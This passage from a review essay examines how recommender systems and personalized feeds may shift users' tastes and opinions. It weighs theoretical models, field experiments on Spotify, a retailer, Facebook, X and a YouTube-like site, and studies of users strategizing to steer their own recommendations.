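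The evidence is theoretical, consisting of Knight's proofs about the model and 1,000 simulated trials with no human participants. The supporting examples are suggestive at best. Knight argues that hip-hop might never have become popular if an algorithm had controlled music discovery in 1978. But Knight also says that radio programmers kept their distance from it for years and that it took two decades to become America's top-selling genre, so human gatekeepers evidently had the same problem. Knight also attributes the recent decline of superhero films to audiences having seen too many, saying the content hadn't changed, but the later films may have been worse.

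Historical records from streaming services could provide a better test. If Knight is right, listeners should have started to tire of genres faster after the services introduced precise recommendations. Dolan mentions this as a possible next step, as well as comparing people who get algorithmic recommendations to those who get more random or human-curated ones.

### A fitness app that tried to measure and motivate

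Zhu and colleagues faced the moving-target problem as designers when they built a fitness app meant to get people walking more by letting them compare themselves with others. Some people find it motivating to see someone doing better, while others prefer to see someone doing worse. Either comparison can also backfire, because a much fitter person may seem out of reach and a less fit one may make the user complacent.

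Each day, the app took a user's step count from a Fitbit tracker and showed it alongside profiles of four other people and their step counts. The user could open one full profile, with details such as the person's job, hobbies and exercise routine. The researchers had invented all the profiles, but participants' comments afterwards suggested that they thought the profiles were real.

A multi-armed bandit chose among three kinds of list. The "downward" list had four people with 10 to 40 percent fewer steps than the user, and the "upward" list had four with 10 to 40 percent more. The "mixed" list had two people below the user and two above, all within about 20 percent of the user's steps. The bandit's reward combined the user's steps that day with the change in their self-rated motivation, on a five-point scale, from before to after they looked at a profile.

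The study enrolled 53 people at an American university, with an average age of 22, and asked them to use the app on 21 days. For the first nine days, everybody got each kind of list three times in random order. After that, the bandit chose the lists for one group, while the other group kept getting random ones. The researchers excluded five people who completed fewer than 14 days.

| | Random lists | Bandit's lists |
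|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 25 | 23 |
| Average daily steps, days 1–9 | 6,617 | 5,978 |
| Average daily steps, days 10–21 | 5,869 | 5,913 |
| Average change in motivation after viewing | +0.02 | +0.15 |

Daily steps fell by 748 in the random group and 65 in the bandit group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two groups ended up at almost the same level. The random group had started higher, so part of its larger fall may just be a return to normal. The difference in motivation was statistically significant in a simple test (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers adjusted for gender, race and age (p = 0.17). With 48 people, the study was too small to detect effects of the size the researchers were looking for.

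It is also unclear whether the bandit learned anybody's preference. Before the study, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about whether they tend to compare themselves upward or downward. The researchers expected the bandit's choices to match these answers more closely over time, but the correlation turned negative. The questionnaire may have measured preference poorly, since it also failed to predict which profiles the random group chose from mixed lists.

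People in the bandit group did become more consistent in whom they chose. Stable differences between people accounted for 36 percent of the variation in their choices, compared with 9 percent in the random group. However, a user who gets only upward lists can choose only upward, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this narrowing, rather than the bandit learning what each person wanted, may explain part of the result.

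The bandit used the mixed list in 13 of 222 recorded sessions after day nine. Only this list let users express a preference for one direction over the other. It also had the largest average gain in motivation in that group, 0.31 points, although an average over so few sessions is very uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest having the program return to the mixed list occasionally, so that a confident but mistaken model can be corrected.

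Zhu and colleagues left leader boards, step goals and competitions out of the app to avoid distorting their measurements. These features are known to motivate people, but they reward looking at those who do better. A user who preferred downward comparison might start looking upward because the app had made walking a contest, and the bandit would then learn a preference that the contest had produced. The researchers acknowledge that leaving these features out may have made the app much worse at getting people to walk.

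As a compromise, the app could stay neutral until it had a good model of the user and then add the goals and competitions. But the model would describe how the user behaves in a neutral app, and nobody knows whether that behavior carries over to a competitive one. Ontañón and Zhu mention a different approach, which they partly used. The bandit predicted how much people would walk after seeing each kind of list, rather than whom they would pick. This avoids having to find a "true" preference, but the predictions would still go out of date if walking more changed how people respond to the lists.

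The study doesn't show that this happened. The researchers faced the moving-target problem as a design dilemma, but they measured general comparison tendencies only at the start, so they couldn't tell whether three weeks of adaptation had changed those tendencies.

### When a system gains by changing its user

In Dean and Morgenstern's example, the service recommends horror because the viewer likes it a little, and the viewer's stronger taste for horror is a side effect. A system that plans ahead can have an incentive to cause such a change.

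Suppose a service is designed to maximize a user's clicks over ten rounds. If it shows familiar content that the user clicks on half the time, it gets 5 clicks on average. Alternatively, it can use the first three rounds to show content that the user clicks on only 30 percent of the time but that changes their taste. If they then click 80 percent of the time in the other seven rounds, the service gets 0.9 + 5.6 = 6.5 clicks on average. A system that maximizes clicks in the next round alone never chooses the second plan, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. The two plans tie after five rounds, so a system that maximizes clicks over more than five rounds does better by changing the user's taste.

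Reinforcement learning methods can plan in this way. Applied to recommendation, the program treats the user and their history as a "state", each recommendation as an action, and the user's feedback as a reward. It learns by experience which actions lead to states with more reward later. If three dull rounds reliably lead to seven good ones, the program can learn to schedule the dull ones, even if its designers never specified that tastes can change or that changing them is useful.

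The planning can also happen outside the program. A company might try two simple algorithms for ten rounds each and keep the one that gets more clicks. If one of them happens to change people's tastes in a profitable direction, the company will choose it without knowing why it did better. In a test of only three rounds, the other algorithm would have got more clicks.

Knight wants platforms to use longer horizons so that they have a reason to help listeners acquire new tastes, but a longer horizon also gives platforms a reason to cultivate whatever taste produces the most clicks. The click count is 6.5 whether the user has learned to enjoy subtitled films or to check angry political videos all day. A long horizon helps the listener only if the platform is maximizing something close to the listener's enjoyment, and clicks may be a poor measure of that.

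Dean and Morgenstern cite Krueger and colleagues (2020), Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) and Carroll and colleagues (2021) as critics of recommenders that use reinforcement learning and shift people's preferences. These critics argue that designers should make avoiding manipulation an explicit goal. Carroll and colleagues ran simulations in which preferences change according to a rule similar to Dean and Morgenstern's. Such simulations can establish that a system would gain from changing users who follow the rule, but not whether real users follow it.

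There is much less evidence from deployed systems. The Spotify experiment suggests that recommendations can change what people look for on their own, but it is not evidence that Spotify's software chose the recommendations for that purpose. To show that, researchers would need to compare a long-horizon system with a short-horizon one on real users and measure their tastes somewhere neither system controlled. A company could run this experiment much more easily than an outside researcher could.

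### What counts as an unchanged preference

Dean and Morgenstern score a system by how close a person's preferences stay to p_0, their initial preferences. It isn't obvious why those should be the standard. A new subscriber's taste in music already reflects years of radio, friends and other apps, and the day they signed up has no special status. People's tastes would also change without the service, so keeping a 15-year-old's taste exactly the same for ten years wouldn't clearly respect it.

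People may not have a definite preference to protect. If they construct their opinion of a sitcom when asked to rate it, and a made-up number changes the rating, then what they "really thought" may be only roughly defined. Changes in taste can also be good, and many people are glad that someone once made them see an opera.

A defender of the baseline can answer that it restricts only the service. Dean and Morgenstern want recommendations that people enjoy and that don't sway them, intentionally or otherwise. Users can still change for other reasons, such as a friend's advice. This answer is stronger for a news feed that could shift political opinions than for a music service that people use partly to discover new music.

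Another option is to compare the person with how they would have turned out under some other feed, such as a chronological or random one. This allows for people changing anyway. Hązła and colleagues showed that a random feed can push people to extremes too, at least in their model, so it isn't a neutral standard, but the comparison is still useful. If two feeds get equal ratings and one leaves people with much narrower tastes, a designer can prefer the other without deciding what an uninfluenced person would look like.

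A designer can also remove the incentive without forbidding the change. In the ten-round example, the service could score every click by how likely the user was to click on that content at the start. The plan that changes the user then scores 0.3 per round, or 3 in total, while the familiar content scores 5. The service no longer gains by shifting tastes, though it may still shift them by accident. But it also gets no credit for helping someone learn to love hip-hop. And it has to estimate how the original user would have reacted, which gets harder to check as the user changes.

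Asking people which changes they want would handle some of these cases. Someone who installs a fitness app to walk more has asked it to change their behaviour. But the app could get them to walk by having them compare themselves with fitter people, and they may not have asked for that to become a lasting habit. Asking them afterwards whether they wanted it doesn't fully settle the question, because by then the app has already changed them.

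## What experiments on real feeds and stores show

To study how personalization affects real people rather than simulated ones, researchers run field experiments, in which a service shows different recommendations to randomly chosen groups of its users. Because the groups are random, a difference between them too large to be luck must come from the recommendations. The effects on what people play and buy are clear, but the effects on what they think are smaller and much less consistent.

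### Podcasts on Spotify

In April and May 2019, Spotify tested podcast suggestions on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. In one group, a program picked the ten using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

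In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, David Holtz and colleagues report that personalization raised podcast listening by 29 percent, from about 77 to 99 plays per 1,000 users. The gain came from people who would otherwise have played nothing, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues measured each listener's range by Shannon entropy, −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of listening that goes to each of 13 categories such as comedy or true crime. It is 0 for someone who sticks to one category and 0.69 for an even split between two. Among people who played anything, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower in the personalized group. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalization on each listener, because the personalized row also drew in many new listeners, who may already have had narrower habits. For people who would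 have listened under either list, the estimated fall was 0.07, about a tenth of the difference between one category and an even split between two. Some of that fall may come from how shows were labelled. A play of a show with four category tags counts as a quarter of a play in each, and the personalized row may have contained more shows with fewer tags.

The audience as a whole became more varied. Listeners' mixes of categories differed 6 percent more from the average mix, on the index that Holtz and colleagues used. Plays were also spread more evenly across shows. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

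The personalized group also played 10 percent more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment didn't change, such as search and the user's library. They may have been returning to shows they had found on the home screen, since the row disappeared once someone played or followed any podcast.

After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared, including those in search and the library. Two weeks of suggestions apparently changed what people tried but had little effect on what they wanted, although Spotify later gave everyone the personalized row, which complicates the comparison.

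### A shop where people discovered the same things

Lee and Hosanagar found nearly the opposite pattern in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017 manuscript, published in a journal in 2019). Their data come from a two-week experiment in August 2013 on 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel headed "People who purchased this item also purchased", another tenth saw a version based on what people had viewed, and the rest saw no panel.

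The panels made sales more concentrated. The purchase-based panel raised the Gini coefficient from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products and from 0.71 to 0.81 for toys. The increase was statistically significant in seven of the shop's 16 departments with that panel and in four with the viewing-based one. Concentration fell significantly in none of the departments with either panel.

Individual shoppers didn't clearly buy a narrower range, but most buyers bought only one item, so there was little range to measure. Lee and Hosanagar therefore looked at which types of product had buyers in common. Shoppers in the purchase-panel group explored more, but they tended to explore the same types of product. The five best-selling types took 14.5 percent of sales in that group, compared with 10 percent in the group with no panel. Those five also shared buyers with an average of 52 other types, compared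 with 36 without the panel.

Fleder and Hosanagar described this possibility in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). Holtz and colleagues illustrate it with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each person goes from one item to two, while the number of different items consumed across the whole market falls from four to two.

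The Spotify result is the reverse. Suppose four listeners all divide their time between comedy and news. If a recommender leads one to listen only to comedy, one to news, one to sport and one to true crime, each person's range halves and the group's doubles. Whether personalization reduces diversity therefore depends on whether diversity is measured for each person or for the group. Homogenization, meaning that people's combined consumption becomes less varied, happened in the shop but not on Spotify.

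Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to different measures, algorithms and settings. Different measures can't explain all of it, because the same measure, the Gini coefficient, fell on Spotify and rose at the retailer. A more likely reason is that the experiments had different comparison groups. Spotify compared personalized suggestions with lists of popular podcasts, which concentrate listening by design, while the retailer compared them with no suggestions. Both results could hold for the same service if personalized suggestions concentrate demand more than no suggestions but less than a bestseller list.

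Lee and Hosanagar found that niche products sold more with the shop's recommendation panels than without them, so small producers did not necessarily lose sales. But popular products gained more, which reduced the niche products' market share.

A self-reinforcing loop had little chance to develop in either experiment. Spotify chose each person's ten podcasts beforehand and never updated them. The retailer recalculated its recommendations every three days, but more than three-quarters of the visitors in the experiment saw no panel, so their behaviour diluted the panels' influence on the data. If everyone had seen a panel, the software would have learned mainly from choices it had already influenced. Homogenization kept growing under that condition in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, so the retailer's result may understate the effect of showing the panels to everyone.

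### Filter bubbles and slanted videos

The best-known worry about personalization is the filter bubble, which Eli Pariser named in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. A filter bubble is a selection of information that mostly fits what a person already believes or likes, because a system has learned to leave out the rest. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme over time.

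The idea that tailored systems change their users combines a claim about what people see with a claim about how it affects them. The first claim has some support. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that a significant share of what people see on Facebook comes from like-minded sources, though algorithmic personalization accounts for less than half of this. People also choose their own friends and pages.

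The largest early test of the claim about attitudes did not support it. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. They then measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports that they found no significant effect between two weeks and three months after the start. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change still substantially altered the political content people saw, and that people used the platforms less.

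Liu and colleagues made recommendations more slanted instead of switching them off. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants started with a video the researchers had chosen, then picked each later one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. In the "balanced" version, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the other side. In the "slanted" version, three took the same side and one took the other. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about the issue a week before and right after.

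The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total. With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Most effects on policy views, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments with this design, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

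These experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. They also detected persuasion. Moderates' views differed depending on whether they started with a liberal or a conservative video, and that difference was two to three times as large as the smallest algorithmic effect the experiments could reliably detect.

But the slanted recommendations changed people's viewing only a little. A shift of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to a quarter to a half of one video per person. A difference that small is unlikely to move opinions on gun control very far. The null result is good evidence that this kind of tilt in recommendations doesn't radicalize ordinary viewers in one sitting, but weak evidence about people who watch mostly one-sided videos for years.

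Liu and colleagues also found little support for the rabbit-hole theory. YouTube's recommendations after an extreme video were, if anything, slightly more moderate. In their fourth experiment, they assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage and still found no substantial change in attitudes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments like Meta's switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that this could miss its effects, because views it had already changed might not change back. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm both on and off without the company's help. They randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

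About a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment. The table compares their results with those of participants who had used the algorithmic feed, and splits each group by the feed the researchers assigned.

| | Chronological before: kept it | Chronological before: switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic before: kept it | Algorithmic before: switched to chronological |
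|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction on all three political measures. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which is small for an individual but large for an effect of changing one app's settings for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these measures. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

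Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news organizations. Some users then followed conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed after the users switched back. The table fits this explanation, since people who already used the algorithmic feed had views close to those the switchers ended up with.

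The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result. The study had data on followed accounts for only about 560 of the people who had started on the chronological feed, so the rise from 8.0 to 11.7 percent amounts to roughly ten extra people. The researchers also didn't randomize which feed people had used before the study. Users who had rejected the default may have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence.

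The experiment is evidence that a feed can shift political views, but it isn't clear evidence of a filter bubble. A filter bubble should push liberals to the left and conservatives to the right, whereas the average shift here was to the right. Unlike a chronological feed, an algorithmic one adds posts from strangers, reorders everything and may favour some kinds of post for all users. The experiment therefore measured the effect of X's whole ranking system, of which personalization is only a part.

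### When a feed promotes what its users don't value

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X's algorithm tends to show users what they disagree with. This contradicts another assumption of the filter-bubble theory, that a system built to maximize engagement will give people what they agree with. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users about their personal values and collected their feeds with a browser extension.

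The survey used a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers took only posts from accounts a person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed. They compared the result with the person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other.

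The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and what the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. Posts about tradition and security did well, while posts about caring and concern for others did badly.

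The part of the feed that looked like a bubble came from people's own choices of whom to follow. The negative correlation shows that the algorithm slightly favoured less congenial posts, but a feed drawn from congenial accounts can still be mostly congenial.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If someone replies to a post because it annoys them, the system may treat the reply as a sign of interest and show them more posts like it. They may then reply to those too, which leads the system to show them even more.

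The loop is plausible, but no experiment has tested it yet. The study's data on personal engagement cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8 percent of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65 in a set of that size. The Stanford HAI article *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That is a stronger claim than the paper makes, and the study's likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

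Another objection is that people's values may not match their tastes in social media. Someone can rank caring above everything else and still enjoy a good argument. A related project, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), partly addresses this by letting people set how much weight their feed gives each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds differed substantially from those ranked by engagement. This is evidence that many people would choose a different feed if asked, but not that they would still prefer it after a month.

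An algorithm can show people more posts they disagree with and still make them more hostile to the other political side, at least right after they read a post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets selected by an engagement-based algorithm left them feeling better about their own political side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did.

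### Learning from a personalized sample

Political experiments mostly involve subjects on which people already have opinions. *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, 2025) used a subject that participants could not have known anything about beforehand. In this laboratory experiment, people learned to sort invented aliens into categories by clicking to reveal their features one at a time.

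Some participants saw a balanced set of aliens. For others, a program modelled on YouTube's recommender built a simple user model that listed how likely the person was to click on each feature. It then selected aliens that would get more clicks, according to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms*. These participants gradually looked at fewer features and saw a narrower range of aliens.

Everyone then had to classify new aliens. According to ScienceBlog's *Recommendation Algorithms Change How You Learn, Not Just What You See*, people who had learned from the personalized selection made many mistakes and were confident about them. When they met a kind of alien they had never seen, they often put it in a familiar category instead of recognizing that they didn't know. In SciTechDaily's *How Your Online Feed Gives You the Illusion of Knowing More*, Bahg says they were more confident when wrong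 than when right.

In a conference abstract, Bahg, Day and Galdo offer an explanation. If learners assume that the features they haven't looked at resemble those they have, a narrow sample will seem more complete than it is. Someone who hears three similar economists on a podcast feed might likewise conclude that economists generally agree.

The aliens were new to everyone, so the participants' earlier opinions can't explain the result, as they often can in studies of news. But the balanced set is a demanding comparison, because someone who learns about economics without an algorithm also gets an uneven sample, from friends, teachers and whichever books the library has. The experiment shows that people can learn less from material selected for clicks than from a well-chosen set of examples, but it didn't test whether a YouTube feed is worse than the sources people would otherwise use.

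### How much weight the null results can bear

Three months without Facebook's ranking in 2020 had no detectable effect on people's attitudes. If the ranking had been actively keeping them polarized, removing it should have made some difference. Liu and colleagues also describe a study by Haroon and colleagues of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions.

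Short exposure is the most obvious limitation. Suppose one evening of slanted videos shifts a person's views by 0.01 on the scale Liu and colleagues used, too little for their experiments to detect. If the shifts lasted and added up, 20 such evenings would shift the person's views by 0.2. If each wore off by the next morning, there would be no lasting change. Liu and colleagues surveyed people immediately after the videos, so their results can't distinguish between these cases.

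Another problem is that most adults who joined the Meta experiment had already used ranked feeds, so it tested whether removing the algorithm reverses its effects, as one arm of the X experiment did. The X results make it reasonable to suspect that some effects happen early and then persist. If so, people who are new to an algorithmic feed should change more than people who have used one for years. Researchers can check this prediction, so the possibility of early effects shouldn't become an excuse to dismiss every null result.

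Even a larger or longer experiment of the same kind couldn't detect effects that reach both groups, a point that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises about the Meta study. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will read those posts too.

Let Y(a, b) be a person's level of polarization, where a describes their own feed and b describes everyone else's, with 1 for algorithmic and 0 for chronological. An experiment that switches a small number of individuals measures Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), because nearly everyone else keeps the algorithm. The effect of introducing the algorithm for the whole population is

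Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The second bracket is the effect on a person of everyone else having an algorithmic feed. Even if the first bracket is zero, this effect could be large or zero. To estimate it, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once and compare them with communities that kept their old feeds. This comparison would still miss part of the effect if the people who write the most popular posts have audiences in both groups.

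## How people change their behaviour to steer recommendations

In the experiments on Spotify, X and the YouTube-like site, researchers changed what people saw and measured how they reacted. People who strategize choose what to like, skip or ignore partly to influence their own later recommendations.

### Enjoyment now and enjoyment later

Cen and colleagues contrast the strategic user with a naive one, who responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. In round t, the service shows an item Z_t. The user responds with a behaviour B_t, such as watching to the end or pressing "like", and gets enjoyment worth U(Z_t, B_t). A strategic user chooses how to respond so as to maximize the expected total over all T rounds,

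U(Z_1, B_1) + U(Z_2, B_2) + … + U(Z_T, B_T),

given their beliefs about how the algorithm uses past behaviour to pick later items. If T = 1, the two users behave identically, because there is no later feed to protect.

Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a viewer now, but they believe that clicking on it will fill the next ten slots with cat videos. They will be tired of cats by then, so each slot will be worth 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5. Clicking yields 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, and ignoring the video yields 10 × 0.5 = 5. A strategic viewer therefore ignores the video, while a naive viewer, who considers only its immediate value, clicks. If only three slots remained, the strategic viewer would click too, because clicking would yield 1.6 and ignoring the video 1.5.

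The decision also depends on what the viewer believes. If they think there is only a one-in-five chance that a click will bring a flood of cat videos, clicking is worth 5.4 on average, so they should click. If they think the algorithm counts only likes, they can watch the video, withhold the like and expect 1 + 5 = 6. But if the service tracks viewing time, they will get the flood anyway and end up with 3.

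A naive user behaves the same way whatever they believe about the algorithm and however many rounds are left. Researchers can therefore test for strategic behaviour by changing what people believe about the algorithm, or their stake in later recommendations, while keeping the items the same.

### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues did this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people from an online panel and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme results.

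Each person had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player drew the songs at random from popular tracks in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did. Only the instructions varied, in a 3-by-2 design. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend new artists to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like.

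In the first session, the researchers asked all participants to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, they repeated that request to one group, told another that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told a third that it would give more weight to listening time.

People who read that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for people who read that listening time mattered. After adjustment for the first session, the likes group gave 2.9 more ratings than the group with no new information, and the listening-time group gave 3.0 fewer. The message about listening time didn't mention ratings, so people apparently already believed that music services use likes, and rated fewer songs once they thought something else counted.

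People who were promised personal recommendations also changed their behaviour, listening to each song for roughly a fifth less time. The table shows the average increase in their other activity compared with people who expected no recommendations.

| Participants | Extra ratings | Extra skips within five seconds | Extra other clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Under 35 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
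| Over 35 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Use music services more than once a week | 4.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Use them less often | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The promise affected frequent listeners more, which fits the theory because they have more to gain from good recommendations. But most of the estimated differences between groups are imprecise. Only the gap in fast skips between age groups and the gap in ratings between frequent and infrequent listeners were statistically significant.

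### Strategy or cooperation

One worry is demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researchers want. A participant who reads that likes matter may press "like" more often just to be helpful.

Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations gave no hint about which behaviour to change, and that each participant saw only one version of it. This is a good answer for that half of the experiment. They also point out that people changed behaviour the instructions hadn't mentioned, which is true of the fall in ratings. Their other example is weaker. They describe a "significant" change in how much listening time varied from song to song among people who read that likes mattered, but they report in their results section that it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06).

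They also argue that demand effects wouldn't differ by age. In their summary, younger people responded to the promise with more fast skips and fewer likes, and older people did the opposite. The table doesn't support this, because both age groups gave more ratings and made more fast skips when they expected recommendations.

It is harder to explain why the message about what the algorithm tracked had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. Under the model, people who expect no recommendations have no reason to care what the algorithm tracks. Cen and colleagues suggest that these participants carried over habits from Spotify. They may also have wanted to give the study useful data, and so used whichever signal they were told the algorithm tracked. The gap between 11.7 and 6.4 ratings is therefore strong evidence that people adapt to what they think an algorithm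 measures, but weaker evidence that they do so to get better recommendations.

The promise of recommendations is a better test of that motive, though part of its effect may come from the fixed session length. Every session lasted five minutes, so people who skipped more heard more songs and had more chances to rate them. When Cen and colleagues analysed ratings per song heard, the increase was no longer statistically significant. People probably changed mainly by going through songs faster. That can still be strategic, since a listener who cuts a good song short to judge another gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later. But people may also have treated a "music discovery" study as a sampling task.

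People don't always seem to notice that they are adapting. In a survey afterwards, 53 percent said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted between sessions. But even participants who said they had not changed gave more ratings after reading that likes mattered, and fewer after reading that listening time mattered.

### How common it is outside the laboratory

In the same survey, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them on the services they normally use. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the free-text answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47 percent as definite strategization, 28 percent as none and 25 percent as unclear.

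The 47 percent figure is exploratory and shaky. It varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so results of 30 or 65 percent would not have been unusual. The question also gave examples of strategization, and the respondents had just taken part in a study of algorithms. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, the theoretical paper by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, cites the experiment as showing that over half of users consciously strategize on online platforms, which is more than this figure supports.

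A more direct survey found higher numbers. In May 2025, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata questioned 100 American users of social media, streaming and music services for their paper *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025). Ninety-two believed that their actions affected their own future recommendations. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to get more like it, and 62 had deliberately avoided interacting with something to get less like it.

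Respondents could answer "yes" on the basis of a single occasion, so these numbers don't measure how much of anyone's behaviour is strategic. Both surveys also recruited from panels of people who do paid tasks online, who may understand tracking better than most people. It seems safe to conclude that strategization is common, but not that it accounts for a large share of clicks.

### Tactics and what they do to the data

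Many tactics give a false sign of indifference, as when a listener skips a song they enjoy, while others give a false sign of interest. Some participants in the music study leave a playlist running for a day or two to pull their recommendations towards a genre, and some play music they dislike so that a service stops basing recommendations on what they have been listening to. One participant searches for products on Google to see advertisements for them.

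When people use a private window to keep a search from influencing their recommendations or advertisements, they leave a gap in the record rather than a false entry. Separate accounts may even improve the data because each has a more consistent history, although the service may count one person as several. One participant keeps several YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect the main one.

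The most elaborate tactic came from a participant who tries to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube. This person clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they enjoy, subscribes to dozens of channels, and sometimes leaves the room while a video plays. They then use their subscriptions to find what they want to watch. They do this to keep getting new things and avoid being "pigeonholed". A user model could not learn this person's tastes from likes alone, but it might still infer them from which subscriptions they watch.

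Between December 2022 and April 2023, Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people, most of them aged 18 to 25, and counted the tactics they used. The most common was pressing the "Not interested" button, which 21 people did. Twenty deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them, 19 ran new searches to change their feeds, and 14 clicked on posts for that purpose. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. One of them left an app after a couple of videos about OpenAI led to a feed full of AI content, and saw less of it on returning.

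### Folk theories of algorithms

People choose these tactics based on what researchers call folk theories, which are users' informal explanations of what a technical system does. These theories come from experience, friends and online advice, and they change as people notice new things. Klug and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues review, found that TikTok users often assume the algorithm favours videos based on engagement, posting time and the number of hashtags. Posting time and hashtags matter mainly to people who post videos and want an audience.

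Folk theories can be detailed. One participant in Li and colleagues' study noticed that pressing "Not interested" didn't remove a topic immediately. She concluded that the platform was testing her by showing her slightly less of the topic, checking whether she noticed, and then reducing it again. She might be right, but a feed that gave little weight to each press would look much the same to her.

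In ordinary use, people have few chances to correct a wrong theory of how a recommender works. A viewer who avoids every cat video, for fear that one click would fill their feed with them, never finds out whether it would. Their normal feed then seems to prove that the tactic works. This resembles the self-reinforcing loop in a user model, except that here the user holds the untested belief about the system. The remedy in both cases is to test the belief, which for this viewer means clicking on a few cat videos and seeing what happens.

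Some people correctly see that searching affects their feed but expect it to give them more control than it does. A participant who had searched many times for the anime *Haikyuu!!* got a feed full of its merchandise. When she moved on to another series and searched for that instead, the *Haikyuu!!* posts kept coming. Another participant searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious.

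These studies rely on interviews and self-reports, so they can show what people believe and try, but not how often the tactics succeed. Cen and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure that either, because its songs were chosen at random and liking them couldn't improve the selection.

### Steering other people's feeds

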